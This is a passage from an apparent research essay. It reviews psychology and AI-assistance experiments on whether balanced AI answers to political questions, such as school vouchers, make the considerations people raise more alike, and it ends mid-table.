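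This experiment used two different values, so it resembles an ordinary balanced answer more closely than the voucher study does. It also suggests a problem with counting frames by words alone. If campaigners for and against gay rights both write "moral", a researcher who counts value words will record agreement, even though the campaigners may have very little in common.

In *The Interplay of News Frames on Cognitive Complexity*, Dhavan Shah and colleagues (2004) used news stories about urban growth that emphasized either gains or losses and concerned either individuals or society. The effect of one frame on the complexity of people's responses depended on which other frame it was combined with. A company could in principle look for combinations that lead readers to think more broadly. But these frames were not arguments for and against a policy, and people could think in more complex ways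 while still all thinking alike.

In *Switching Trains of Thought* (1997), Vincent Price, David Tewksbury and Elizabeth Powers gave students a story about possible cuts in state funding for their university. Every version had the same core facts, but the opening and closing paragraphs emphasized conflict, human interest or the consequences for students. The emphasis affected which topics students raised when they listed their thoughts, and thoughts of one kind seemed to displace thoughts of other kinds.

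These students had a personal stake in the outcome, which partly answers the worry that framing only affects people who do not care. But each read a story with a single emphasis. Someone who reads about conflict, personal stories and consequences in the same article might think about all three, or only about whichever came first.

### What a list leaves out of mind

An answer with several considerations can also make readers think they have seen all the important ones. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in *Fault Trees* (1978) by showing people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch was the cause.

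People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 percent of failures to the final branch, "all other problems". A different group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose to only about 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

A balanced answer resembles the shortened diagram. A reader who sees two reasons for vouchers and two against might assume that these cover most of the debate, even if the answer ends by saying that there are other views. The mother of the disabled boy would notice that his rights were missing, as a car owner whose starter motor had just failed would notice that the diagram omitted it. Her neighbors probably wouldn't notice, though they might have thought of disabled pupils if they had been given no list,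 or an obviously incomplete one.

The analogy is imperfect. A car has a limited set of parts, and the participants were estimating frequencies, while people who read about vouchers do not normally estimate what percentage of the debate they have seen. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a brief reminder of other views at the end of an answer would do much to protect variety in how people frame a debate.

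### How a frame changes what comes to mind

Psychologists have proposed several ways framing could work, each with different implications for balanced answers. One is accessibility, the ease with which an idea comes to mind. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that people answering a survey question usually draw on whichever considerations come to mind most easily. Having just read a consideration makes it easier to recall, whether or not the reader thinks it is a good one. If framing works this way, everyone who reads a balanced answer on vouchers should become more likely, at least for a while, to mention the considerations it lists from both sides.

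Frames may also work by changing how important people judge a consideration to be. After their Ku Klux Klan rally study, described earlier, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley ran a second experiment to distinguish this from accessibility. They timed how quickly people recognized words connected with free speech and public order, because people recognize a word faster when the idea is already active in their minds. The frames had no clear effect on speed, but they changed how important people said the two values were.

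That result is evidence for judged importance, but it doesn't rule out accessibility. A story about a Klan rally will bring both free speech and violence to most readers' minds however a journalist frames it, so there is little difference in speed to detect. Frames might do more to bring an idea to mind on an issue such as vouchers, where many people would not otherwise think of religious schools.

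If frames work by changing which considerations people think are important, the source of a frame matters too. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same frames on aid to the poor either to Colin Powell, the widely respected retired general, or to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. The frames affected opinion only when they were attributed to Powell. A source that people trust to be neutral may influence their sense of what is important more than an advocate can, since readers expect an advocate to be selective. The political balance of an AI answer might then make its selection of considerations more influential.

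Reading both sides may make people more careful. In *Framing Theory*, Chong and Druckman argue that people consciously weigh a frame's relevance only when they have a reason to, and that hearing an opposing argument can give them one. A mother who compares the case for parental choice with the case for public funding may conclude that neither addresses her concern about her son's bus ride. She could then repeat the AI answer's arguments without changing her own priorities. AI companies presumably hope for this outcome, but making the arguments more accessible in memory would not be enough to produce it.

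A reader may also learn something new. If she did not know that vouchers can pay for religious schooling, the answer gives her a consideration she could not have raised before. Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, a 2015 working paper, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. Many experiments combine the two, because an article that stresses a consideration usually also provides facts about it. An answer that informs people who have never thought about vouchers may make the debate more varied, as long as they do not all learn the same two facts.

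None of these three mechanisms directly explains why the voucher readers listed fewer thoughts. Research on memory suggests a fourth, in which retrieving some ideas makes others harder to retrieve. In a 1968 experiment, Norman Slamecka had people learn lists of words and then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. Those given the reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who weren't. A balanced answer could similarly remind readers of some of what they know about vouchers and make the rest harder to recall.

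Query theory, a related idea about decisions, holds that people judge options by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the reasons they think of first make later ones harder to recall. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing the order of people's thoughts reduced the effect of framing on their choices from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. Each figure comes from about 1,700 people.

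These were choices about risk and when to receive money, so the figures do not transfer to political argument. But if order matters in a similar way, the common habit of putting supporters first and critics second could affect readers in a way that comparing the two sides' word counts would not detect. The effect would also be the same for every reader, which an assistant could easily avoid by varying the order between users.

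The predictions differ enough for an experiment to separate them.

| Mechanism | What a reader of a balanced answer should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Mention the listed considerations from both sides, including ones she thinks are weak | She mentions only the arguments she finds convincing |
| Judged importance | Give more weight to listed considerations if she trusts the source | The effect is as large for a source she distrusts |
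| Learning | Mention considerations that were new to her | Only considerations she already knew become more common |
| Interference in memory | List fewer of her own considerations, but recognize them when someone names them | She no longer thinks they matter even when someone names them |

The last row matters most for the earlier distinction between replacing people's considerations and adding to them. Suppose researchers asked people about vouchers a week before they read a balanced answer, then asked again afterwards, giving them as many answer boxes as they wanted. If a reader had dropped the bus ride from her list, the researchers could ask how much it mattered to her. If she said it still mattered a great deal, the answer had only kept it from coming to mind, and a neighbor's remark about buses might bring it back.

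## Experiments on how long frames last and whether conversation spreads them

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people answered questions soon after reading something. The fourth premise is that the effect of an AI answer lasts, or that its readers pass it on. Researchers have studied this much less. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) observe in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* that political debates go on for months, but most framing studies examine a single moment.

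The longer studies also mostly measured which side people took. This limits their use here, because a balanced answer is not supposed to change that. They can show how fast a frame's effect on opinion fades, but its effect on which considerations people raise may fade faster or more slowly.

### How quickly an effect fades

Estimates of how long a frame's effect lasts vary widely. In a 2003 experiment, described below, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson contacted participants again after ten days and found that the frame no longer affected their opinions. *Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) cites Lecheler's earlier work with Claes de Vreese, in which a single news frame still had a visible effect after two weeks.

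Longer arguments may have more lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had members of the public and policy professionals read opinion pieces on subjects such as a flat tax. Roughly half of the immediate effect on the public's opinions remained after ten days, and most of that half remained after a month. But op-eds are one-sided and usually full of facts, so readers probably learn more from them than from a short balanced answer.

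That difference matters because, as Lecheler notes, an idea's accessibility fades faster than learned information. A reader who learned from an AI answer that vouchers can pay for religious schooling may still know it a month later. If the answer only reminded her of something she already knew about public funding, she may have stopped thinking about it within days.

David Tewksbury and colleagues (2000) came closer to measuring content in *The Interaction of News and Advocate Frames*. They gave people differently framed news articles about large hog farms and examined how readers interpreted the issue and what they thought of the farms. The frames influenced those interpretations, and some of the influence remained three weeks later. This is useful evidence that a frame's influence on how people understand an issue can last, but each article emphasized one frame. Hog farms were also probably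 new to many readers, and frames might have less influence in a familiar debate.

### Hearing the two sides at different times

Two strong opposing frames tend to cancel each other out when people read them together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested what happens when people read them days or weeks apart, using the Patriot Act (an American counterterrorism law) and a plan to manage urban growth. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The exceptions were people who had formed a judgment as they read. Their opinions were more stable because they could later recall that judgment without having to remember the arguments behind it.

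The same difference probably exists among people who use AI. A voter who asks about vouchers to decide how to vote is likely to form an opinion on the spot, and it may last, while a student who asks for help with an essay can hand in the essay without forming an opinion.

Chong and Druckman's *Counterframing Effects* (2013) examined what happens when an opposing frame arrives after the first one. The counterframe's effect depended on its timing, on repetition, and on how firmly people held the opinion they had formed after the first frame. People with weak opinions tended to follow the later message, while people with strong opinions resisted it. Most people's opinions on vouchers are probably weak, so an assistant's framing should be vulnerable to later messages, such as a campaign advertisement or the rural parent's complaint about the suburbs.

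However, both studies measured the direction of people's opinions. The school voucher experiment suggested that a counterframe a month later could undo a frame's effect on opinion and still leave people thinking of vouchers as a question of equality.

### An experiment on repetition

Lecheler and de Vreese ran a larger experiment on timing with 1,324 people in the Netherlands, published as *What a Difference a Day Makes?* (2013). Participants read a news article about Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined the European Union in 2007. One version stressed the opportunities the two countries offered the EU market, and the other stressed the risks. Participants then rated how much they thought the two countries would benefit the market on a seven-point scale. Those who read the opportunity version averaged 4.27, and those who read the risk version averaged 3.29.

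The researchers contacted each person once more, either 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later. Some people read another article with the same emphasis, some read one with the opposite emphasis, and the rest read nothing new. The table gives average opinions after the second article.

| Delay between articles | Opportunities twice | Risks twice | Opportunities, then risks | Risks, then opportunities |
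|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.61 | 3.30 | 3.86 | 3.33 |
| One day | 4.52 | 2.83 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| One week | 4.48 | 2.70 | 3.97 | 4.03 |
| Two weeks | 4.24 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.94 |

Lecheler concludes that repetition consolidates a frame's effect without adding to it. Among people who read the same frame twice, two weeks apart, the gap between those who read the opportunity frame and those who read the risk frame was 0.80 after the first article and 0.79 after the second. With a one-day delay, the gap grew from 1.25 to 1.69, but no group's average changed significantly. The effect therefore persisted in full, at least on the day of the second reading. It is impossible to say how much of it came from the first article, because the researchers asked for opinions right after the second.

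Her other main conclusion is that the latest frame has the strongest influence. People who read opposing articles did move toward the second one, significantly so in six of the eight groups. But when the articles were a day or a week apart, their order made almost no difference. Both groups finished near the middle of the scale, about a tenth of a point apart, which looks a lot like the two articles cancelling each other out. The latest article had a clearer advantage after two weeks, at 0.43 points. With 58 people in those two groups, though, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

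Only 6 percent of these people saw any news about the issue in the two weeks between contacts, and hardly anyone discussed it. During a referendum on vouchers, by contrast, people would hear competing messages almost every day.

The two articles in the experiment supported opposite conclusions, but both treated enlargement as an economic matter. This is the experiment's most interesting feature for framing convergence, though the researchers did not set out to test it. Someone who read about risks and then opportunities had read twice about the economy, and not at all about corruption, migration or the idea of a united Europe. In this sense, the groups that the researchers treated as reading competing frames had read the same frame repeatedly. Participants answered questions only about economic benefits, so the results cannot show whether they came to think of enlargement mainly in economic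 terms.

### Asking the same assistant again

A person who regularly asks one assistant about schools is in a similar position. Each balanced answer contains both sides, so neither benefits from being heard most recently. But she may hear the same considerations each time.

Suppose that each reading restores the answer's effect on what she thinks about to full strength, and the effect then halves every ten days. Restoring it to the same level each time fits the Dutch finding that repetition does not add up, although that finding concerns direction. If she asks every T days, the average strength of the effect over the year, as a share of its full strength, is

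(10 / (T × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/10))

That gives 79 percent for someone who asks weekly, 42 percent for someone who asks monthly, and 4 percent for someone who asks once a year. The yearly figure is probably the most realistic for vouchers, because the usage data implied that the average ChatGPT user has between three and twenty political conversations a year, spread over many subjects.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the effect keeps halving. If the effect levels off at half its original strength, as the op-ed results roughly suggest, even someone who asks once a year will keep about half of the effect. Varied answers would also change the result, because a reader who sees different considerations each time could finish the year with more ways of thinking about schools than she had at the start.

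Druckman and colleagues found one reason to expect early frames to last longer than most experiments suggest. Participants in framing studies usually read whatever the researcher gives them, but in their experiment on health care policy, some could choose what to read between sessions. Those participants kept the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejected later ones. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the early frame several times.

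This can be consistent with the Dutch experiment, where repetition did not increase the effect. Repetition can make an effect more resistant to change without making it larger, and Lecheler and de Vreese did not test how people who had read the same frame twice would respond to an opposing one.

People who use an assistant choose what to read next by asking follow-up questions. Someone who has just read that vouchers take money from public schools may ask how much money, and then whether schools can cut their costs to match. After three such questions, she knows a lot about school finance and has spent ten minutes treating vouchers as a financial matter. The comparison with the health care study is loose, because people in that study were choosing articles that fitted an opinion. Still, a first answer could easily direct a whole conversation, and the legal rights of disabled pupils seem unlikely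 to come up in this one.

### Conversation among people who read different things

Druckman and Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* (2003) is the main experiment on whether talking to other people corrects the effect of a frame. They asked 261 participants for their opinions on a proposal to reform American campaign finance. One newspaper article framed the proposal as a threat to free speech, and another framed it as a way to reduce the power of special interests.

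The experiment had seven conditions. In two, people read one of the articles and gave their opinions without discussing it. In two more, they talked in small groups before giving their opinions, and everyone in a group had read the same article. In another two, the groups included readers of each article. The seventh was a comparison group that read neither article and had no discussion.

Among people who did not talk, support for reform depended on whether they had read the free-speech article or the special-interests article. Talking with people who had read the same article did not change this effect, but after people talked with readers of the other article, readers of both articles held similar opinions.

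These results concern the direction of people's opinions. Druckman and Nelson also asked people how important they thought considerations such as free speech were, which comes closer to measuring what people think about. But rating an item on a researcher's list is easier than raising it unprompted, and that difference matters for framing convergence.

The experiment was also fairly small. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 37 people. Members of a discussion group influence one another, so they aren't independent observations, and there were far fewer groups than people. The broad contrast between mixed and unmixed groups is plausible, but a study this small can't establish that mixed conversation removes a framing effect entirely.

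### If everyone has read the same answer

A group whose members have all read the same AI answer resembles one whose members have all read the same article. They know the same considerations, and there may be nobody to tell them what the answer left out. Their conversation would then lack the variety that allowed discussion to correct framing in the experiment. Druckman and Nelson did not test this inference. Their articles each took one side, whereas a balanced answer gives readers arguments from both.

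For that reason, conversation among readers of a balanced answer would have no slant to correct, but it could fail to correct an omission. Four neighbors who have read about parental choice and public funding might have a lively, fair-minded argument about vouchers without anyone mentioning disabled pupils.

The four neighbors might also do better than the people in the experiment. Probably few participants had much personal experience of campaign finance, but most adults have been to school and many have children in school. If the disabled boy's mother is one of the neighbors, she can bring up his rights without an article prompting her.

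The inference also requires a template to reach far more people than the usage data suggest. If a share *s* of the population has read the answer and people mix at random, a reader who talks with three other people has a 1 − *s*³ chance of meeting at least one who has not read it. That chance is 99 percent when 20 percent of the population has read the answer, which is the top of the estimated range for a leading issue. It is 88 percent when half have read it and 27 percent when nine-tenths have.

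Most conversations should therefore still include somebody who hasn't read the answer. But people don't mix at random. Friends tend to share sources, and a class may discuss an answer that every pupil has just read. Some people who haven't read the answer will also have no view on vouchers to contribute.

### Which considerations come up in conversation

Groups tend to discuss information their members already share. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of his good points, 24 percent did so in one version of the task, even though the groups could have put together the full picture by talking.

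A consideration that everyone in a group knows is more likely to come up partly because more people can mention it. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any consideration she knows. A consideration that only one of them knows will come up in 30 percent of conversations, while one that all four know will come up in 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴).

Conversation could therefore make the considerations in a template more prominent even if nobody thinks they are especially good. If four parents have read the same answer about vouchers and each has one private concern, they will probably discuss most of the answer but only one or two of the concerns.

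This effect is large in the laboratory. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups mentioned more of the information everyone shared than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Recording what people mention also measures content better than most framing studies do.

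However, the tasks usually had a right answer and used facts the researchers had just handed out. A parent who has thought about her son's bus ride every morning for years has a reason to bring it up. Her chance of mentioning it may be closer to 90 percent than 30, and if so, it will come up more often than anything in the template.

Even a mixed conversation can make its members' thinking more alike. In Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, people who had read only about free speech presumably heard about special interests, and vice versa. Their opinions no longer differed by which article they had read, but they may also have left with the same two considerations in mind. As with reading an AI answer, the group as a whole loses variety only if its members drop the concerns they came with.

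### From readers to people who never asked

In *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* (2005), Vincent Price, Lilach Nir and Joseph Cappella varied the framing of online group discussions among American adults and examined the arguments people typed as well as their opinions. The framing influenced what people said, but so did their own political leanings and those of others in the group. Participants also raised their own considerations. An assistant's account might likewise shape how a conversation starts but have less influence once people begin answering one another.

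*No Need to Watch* (James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain, 2018) tested whether partisan television can affect the opinions of people who have not seen it. Some participants watched partisan news coverage of energy policy and then joined a discussion with people who had not. The coverage also affected the non-viewers' opinions, through what viewers told them. The effect depended on whether the group contained supporters of one party or both.

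If AI answers spread in this way, more people could adopt a template's frame than read the template. In the earlier model, only readers could adopt the frame, so its estimates of the loss of variety would be too low. But a balanced answer, unlike partisan television, doesn't give people a cause to argue for, so few people will go out of their way to pass it on.

People who read a balanced answer might well repeat only half of it. In the Verasight survey, 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot to win an argument, and someone trying to win needs only the reasons for her own side. Supporters of school vouchers would then mention parental choice, and opponents would mention the loss of public money. Together, the two camps would still spread the same small set of considerations, even though no one was repeating the whole answer.

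### Whether a list survives retelling

Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen studied which frames survive when people pass them on, in *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* (2018). Participants retold political messages in chains, as in the game of telephone. Some messages used an episodic frame, which tells a particular person's story, and others used a thematic frame, which describes the issue in general terms. Episodic frames survived retelling better and kept more of their influence on opinion.

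A list of balanced viewpoints is almost entirely thematic. For example, "Critics argue that vouchers divert resources from public schools" mentions no specific person or event. Kim and colleagues found that AI models rely on abstract principles and unnamed research even in persuasive essays, where a story would help. A mother's story to her neighbors about the private school that refused to provide an aide for her son is better material for retelling than any sentence in the standard answer. The considerations that templates leave out may therefore spread more easily in conversation.

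A chain experiment on a nonpolitical topic used text closer to a balanced answer. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave people information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial agent, which they passed from person to person in chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and messages from different chains grew less alike. People reshaped what they heard to fit their existing view of the risk, and they passed on that view more accurately than the facts.

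The researchers measured both the content of the messages and people's judgments of risk. Many people started with the same balanced information, but their accounts became more varied with retelling instead of converging. Some of the new variety consisted of mistakes, which are a poor substitute for parents' concerns. If most people along a chain already think of vouchers as a matter of money, retelling could also turn a varied answer into another argument about money.

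A two-sided list may survive retelling better if it is short and has a familiar pattern. A person can remember the four words "It's choice against funding" without remembering any of the arguments. No chain experiment seems to have compared such a phrase with a list or a story. A test would need to record which considerations the last person in each chain mentioned, how much those differed between chains, and whether both sides remained.

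People in these chains also had to retell what they had read in their own words. Someone who likes an assistant's answer can instead paste it into a group chat or a class handout, and every recipient reads the same text. This kind of spread doesn't depend on how memorable the list is.

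## Experiments on people who use AI systems

The experiments described so far used news articles, op-eds and conversations between people. In trials with AI systems, the AI's wording has often influenced users. But most of these trials gave people text that favored one side and then measured which side they took, so their results can't show whether a balanced answer narrows the considerations people have in mind. Some trials instead compare what different people write with AI help, which comes closer to testing framing convergence.

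### Assistants that finish people's sentences

In March 2026, the journal *Science Advances* published a study of AI autocomplete led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had instructed to favor one side. Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5.

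People who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who did not, or about an eighth of the distance from a firm no to a firm yes. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people were in effect writing the biased views themselves.

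Warnings did not help. The researchers tried a disclaimer like the ones chatbots display, and Naaman told Scientific American that they had also warned people about the bias before and after the task. This result fits accessibility as an explanation better than judged importance, which should depend more on trust in the source. But about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, so the warnings may not have created much distrust.

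A five-point scale also doesn't measure changes in people's reasons. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," the AI suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Other opponents of the death penalty worry about executing an innocent person or about the cost of decades of appeals. If the suggestion led all of them to write about the Constitution instead, their ratings would not change.

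### What the suggestions did to people's topics

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that generated arguments for one side, and this affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) sorted the text from 1,291 of these sessions into 20 topics. They also interviewed 19 people who had just done a similar task.

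People tended to write about the topics the assistant suggested. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in the posts written with it. Across all topics and both assistants, the frequency of a topic in the suggestions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in its share of people's posts. The figure was still 51 percent when the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, so copying does not explain the whole pattern.

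People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. This figure probably overstates the suggestions' influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had started. Someone already writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the two assistants' users with people who wrote unaided largely avoids this problem, and the users' topics did differ in the directions the suggestions favored.

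In the interviews, people said they decided whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but discussed fake news, mental health and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Another disliked an assistant's positive tone and argued against its points. Readers of both voucher frames may have done something similar when they wrote about equality.

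Bhat and colleagues also mapped every sentence so that those with similar meanings lay close together. The unaided writers' sentences spread across the map, while the sentences of people with an assistant clustered on one side or the other, depending on the assistant's slant. The researchers conclude that people wrote about a narrower set of topics with AI, but they did not report a statistical test of the difference in breadth, and such maps can distort distances. The map also suggests that a population split between the two assistants might cover most of the topics, while a population with only one assistant would not.

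These suggestions appeared inside the text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. A balanced answer about vouchers, by contrast, doesn't interrupt the writer, who can finish reading it before starting to write. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a more neutral or less intrusive assistant might have weaker effects.

### Summaries that nobody meant to slant

A text can favor one side even if nobody asks for that. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. A second read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two other groups read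 GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
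| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries was small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 0.13. The ordinary summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed them separately, whereas the liberal framing moved all three. The experiment had no condition in which readers received a warning.

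Shu and colleagues show that a factual summary may influence people who only wanted to learn some history. Since GPT-4o tended to frame similar events in the same way, it would push many users' opinions in the same direction. But this experiment also measured the direction of opinion, so it can't show whether readers' reasons became more alike.

The comparison text, Wikipedia, is also a shared account that many people read. Replacing it with another shared summary could change what people think about an event without making their accounts of it more alike.

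### Searching with a neutral chatbot

An early experiment on chatbot search did use balanced answers. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief, and then write an essay of 50 to 100 words. Some used an ordinary search engine, some a chatbot based on GPT-4, and others the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to remain neutral.

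| Measure of one-sidedness | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favoring the person's own view, minus those against it | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Essay sentences favoring the person's own view, minus those against it | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Change of attitude toward the person's own side, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Extra agreement with a new article on the person's own side, on a five-point scale | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

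People asked the chatbot more one-sided questions than web searchers asked, but their essays were no more one-sided and their attitudes hardly moved. Chatbot users did favor a new article that supported their side over one that opposed it by a wider margin than web searchers did, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as polarization. The average essay results were nearly identical for the two groups, but the difference between them has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

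In a second experiment, 148 more people used deliberately slanted chatbots, and the researchers compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral ones. The surplus of one-sided queries was about 43 percent when the chatbot agreed with the user, compared with about 16 percent for the neutral chatbots. When the chatbot disagreed, the surplus was only slightly lower than with the neutral ones. The researchers revealed the slant only at the end, so they did not test whether a warning would have helped.

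People can resist the frame they are given. One participant, in a question about student debt, complained about the price of college and asked, "Wouldn't it be better to look at that as the issue". Someone who types this into a chatbot has already decided what the dispute is about, and the answer will probably have to address that view. If people generally put more of their own views into conversations than into search boxes, chatbots might preserve more variety in framing than search engines do.

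The experiment collected most of the data needed to test for convergence. Participants wrote down their initial thoughts before searching and wrote essays afterwards. The researchers coded the 794 essay sentences by which side they supported. If they also coded each sentence by the consideration it raised, they could compare how much considerations varied across people before and after a balanced answer, and between chatbot and web users.

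### Comparing one person's writing with another's

*When Stereotypes GTG*, a 2024 paper on predictive text, describes an earlier study by Padmakumar and He in which people's argumentative essays became more or less alike depending on how diverse the model's suggestions were. This supports the idea that variety across answers matters. But an essay written with AI contains some of the AI's words, so two such essays can be alike even if their writers would give quite different reasons in conversation.

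*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) also compared ideas across writers. Each participant wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. One of the argumentative prompts asked what students should learn at school, which people could answer from their own lives. Participants worked without AI, with a single general assistant, or with two assistants with different roles. AI help improved the essays, and ideas were more diverse among participants with two assistants than among those with one.

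This is good evidence that the design of an assistant can affect variety without any change in its political slant. It doesn't show which part of the design was responsible, because the two assistants differed in their underlying models as well as their roles. The sample was also modest, since 315 of the 562 participants did a separate mathematics task, leaving about 247 for the essays. If the researchers divided them evenly among the three conditions and three argumentative prompts, each combination had about 27 writers.

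After working with AI tutors on the mathematics task, participants solved similar problems without them, which showed what they had learned. A similar step would help with essays. Researchers could have people read a balanced answer about vouchers, take the answer away, and ask them to explain the issue to a friend. People would then have to recall any considerations their explanations shared, because they could not copy them from the answer.

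The effect of AI may depend on when people turn to it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) had people write metaphors with different kinds of AI help and measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to the average of the others. The metaphors became more alike mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, a group with diverse language backgrounds kept its advantage in variety even with AI help. Writing metaphors is very different from debating politics, but the result fits Naaman's habit, which he described to Science News, of writing down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. The mother who is worried about her son's bus ride could do the same.

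AI help may also change whether people take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI help. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of unaided writers had stayed neutral, about 51 percent of heavy users would have. The comparison involved only about 70 people. If participants could choose how much to rely on AI, those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

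The researchers conclude that such essays do not convey what their writers think. This would be a different problem from convergence in framing. A teacher who received thirty neutral essays might think her pupils had no strong opinions, when they had left their opinions out.

### Trials in which AI widened what people considered

AI can also add arguments that people have missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments in which people spent 10 minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some discussions, a program called ArgumentBot introduced, at set intervals, arguments that the participants had not raised. The researchers counted how many different arguments from a prepared list each participant mentioned. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI.

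ArgumentBot differs from a balanced-perspective template because its contribution depends on what people have already said. Parents who had spent five minutes on school funding would hear about something else, perhaps disabled pupils' rights. But the bot can only raise arguments from the researchers' prepared list. If the rural parent's complaint about a subsidy for the suburbs were not on that list, the bot would not raise it, and it would not add to anyone's count.

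A small pilot also suggests that using AI may broaden thinking. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), 29 people reasoned about ethical decisions under rules that prohibited, allowed or required the use of AI. Those required to use it considered more perspectives than those prohibited from using it, by 1.13 standard deviations. One of these two groups had 9 people and the other had 10, so the margin of error is about one standard deviation and the true effect could be small or very large. People who were allowed but not required to use AI scored the same as those prohibited from using it, at 0.87.

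The difference in the diversity of counterarguments was smaller. People scored 1.96 on average when they had to use AI and 1.47 when they could not. The pilot is too small to establish this difference either, but if larger trials found the same, it would suggest that AI makes people aware of more perspectives without helping them as much to argue against their own position.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) looks for benefits in another way. In its experiment, some people discussed a policy topic with a chatbot and others chatted about travel, to test whether any changes in people's views resembled those in earlier deliberative polls. This is a sensible standard because some changes of mind are improvements. However, it compares people's attitudes, not their reasons for them.

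### How an average can hide a loss of variety

The ArgumentBot study and the ethics pilot scored each person separately. A trial of balanced answers that did the same could miss a loss of variety across the group.

Suppose 160 people list considerations about vouchers without reading anything first. Each lists two, and the answers are spread evenly over 20 considerations, so 16 people raise each one. Another 160 people first read the same balanced answer, which contains four of the 20. Each then lists three of those four and one of the other 16. The second group averages four considerations per person, twice as many as the first.

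Across the group, however, 120 people now raise each of the four listed considerations, while only 10 raise each of the others. The effective number of considerations falls from 20 to 6.9. Two people picked at random from the first group have about a 19 percent chance of sharing at least one consideration, while two from the second group always share at least two.

The table also includes two other possible results. In one, readers keep all their unlisted considerations and add listed ones. In the other, each reader receives a different set of four considerations, picked at random from the 20, and then writes down three of those and one more.

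| What 160 people did | Average per person | Effective number | People raising each consideration outside the standard answer |
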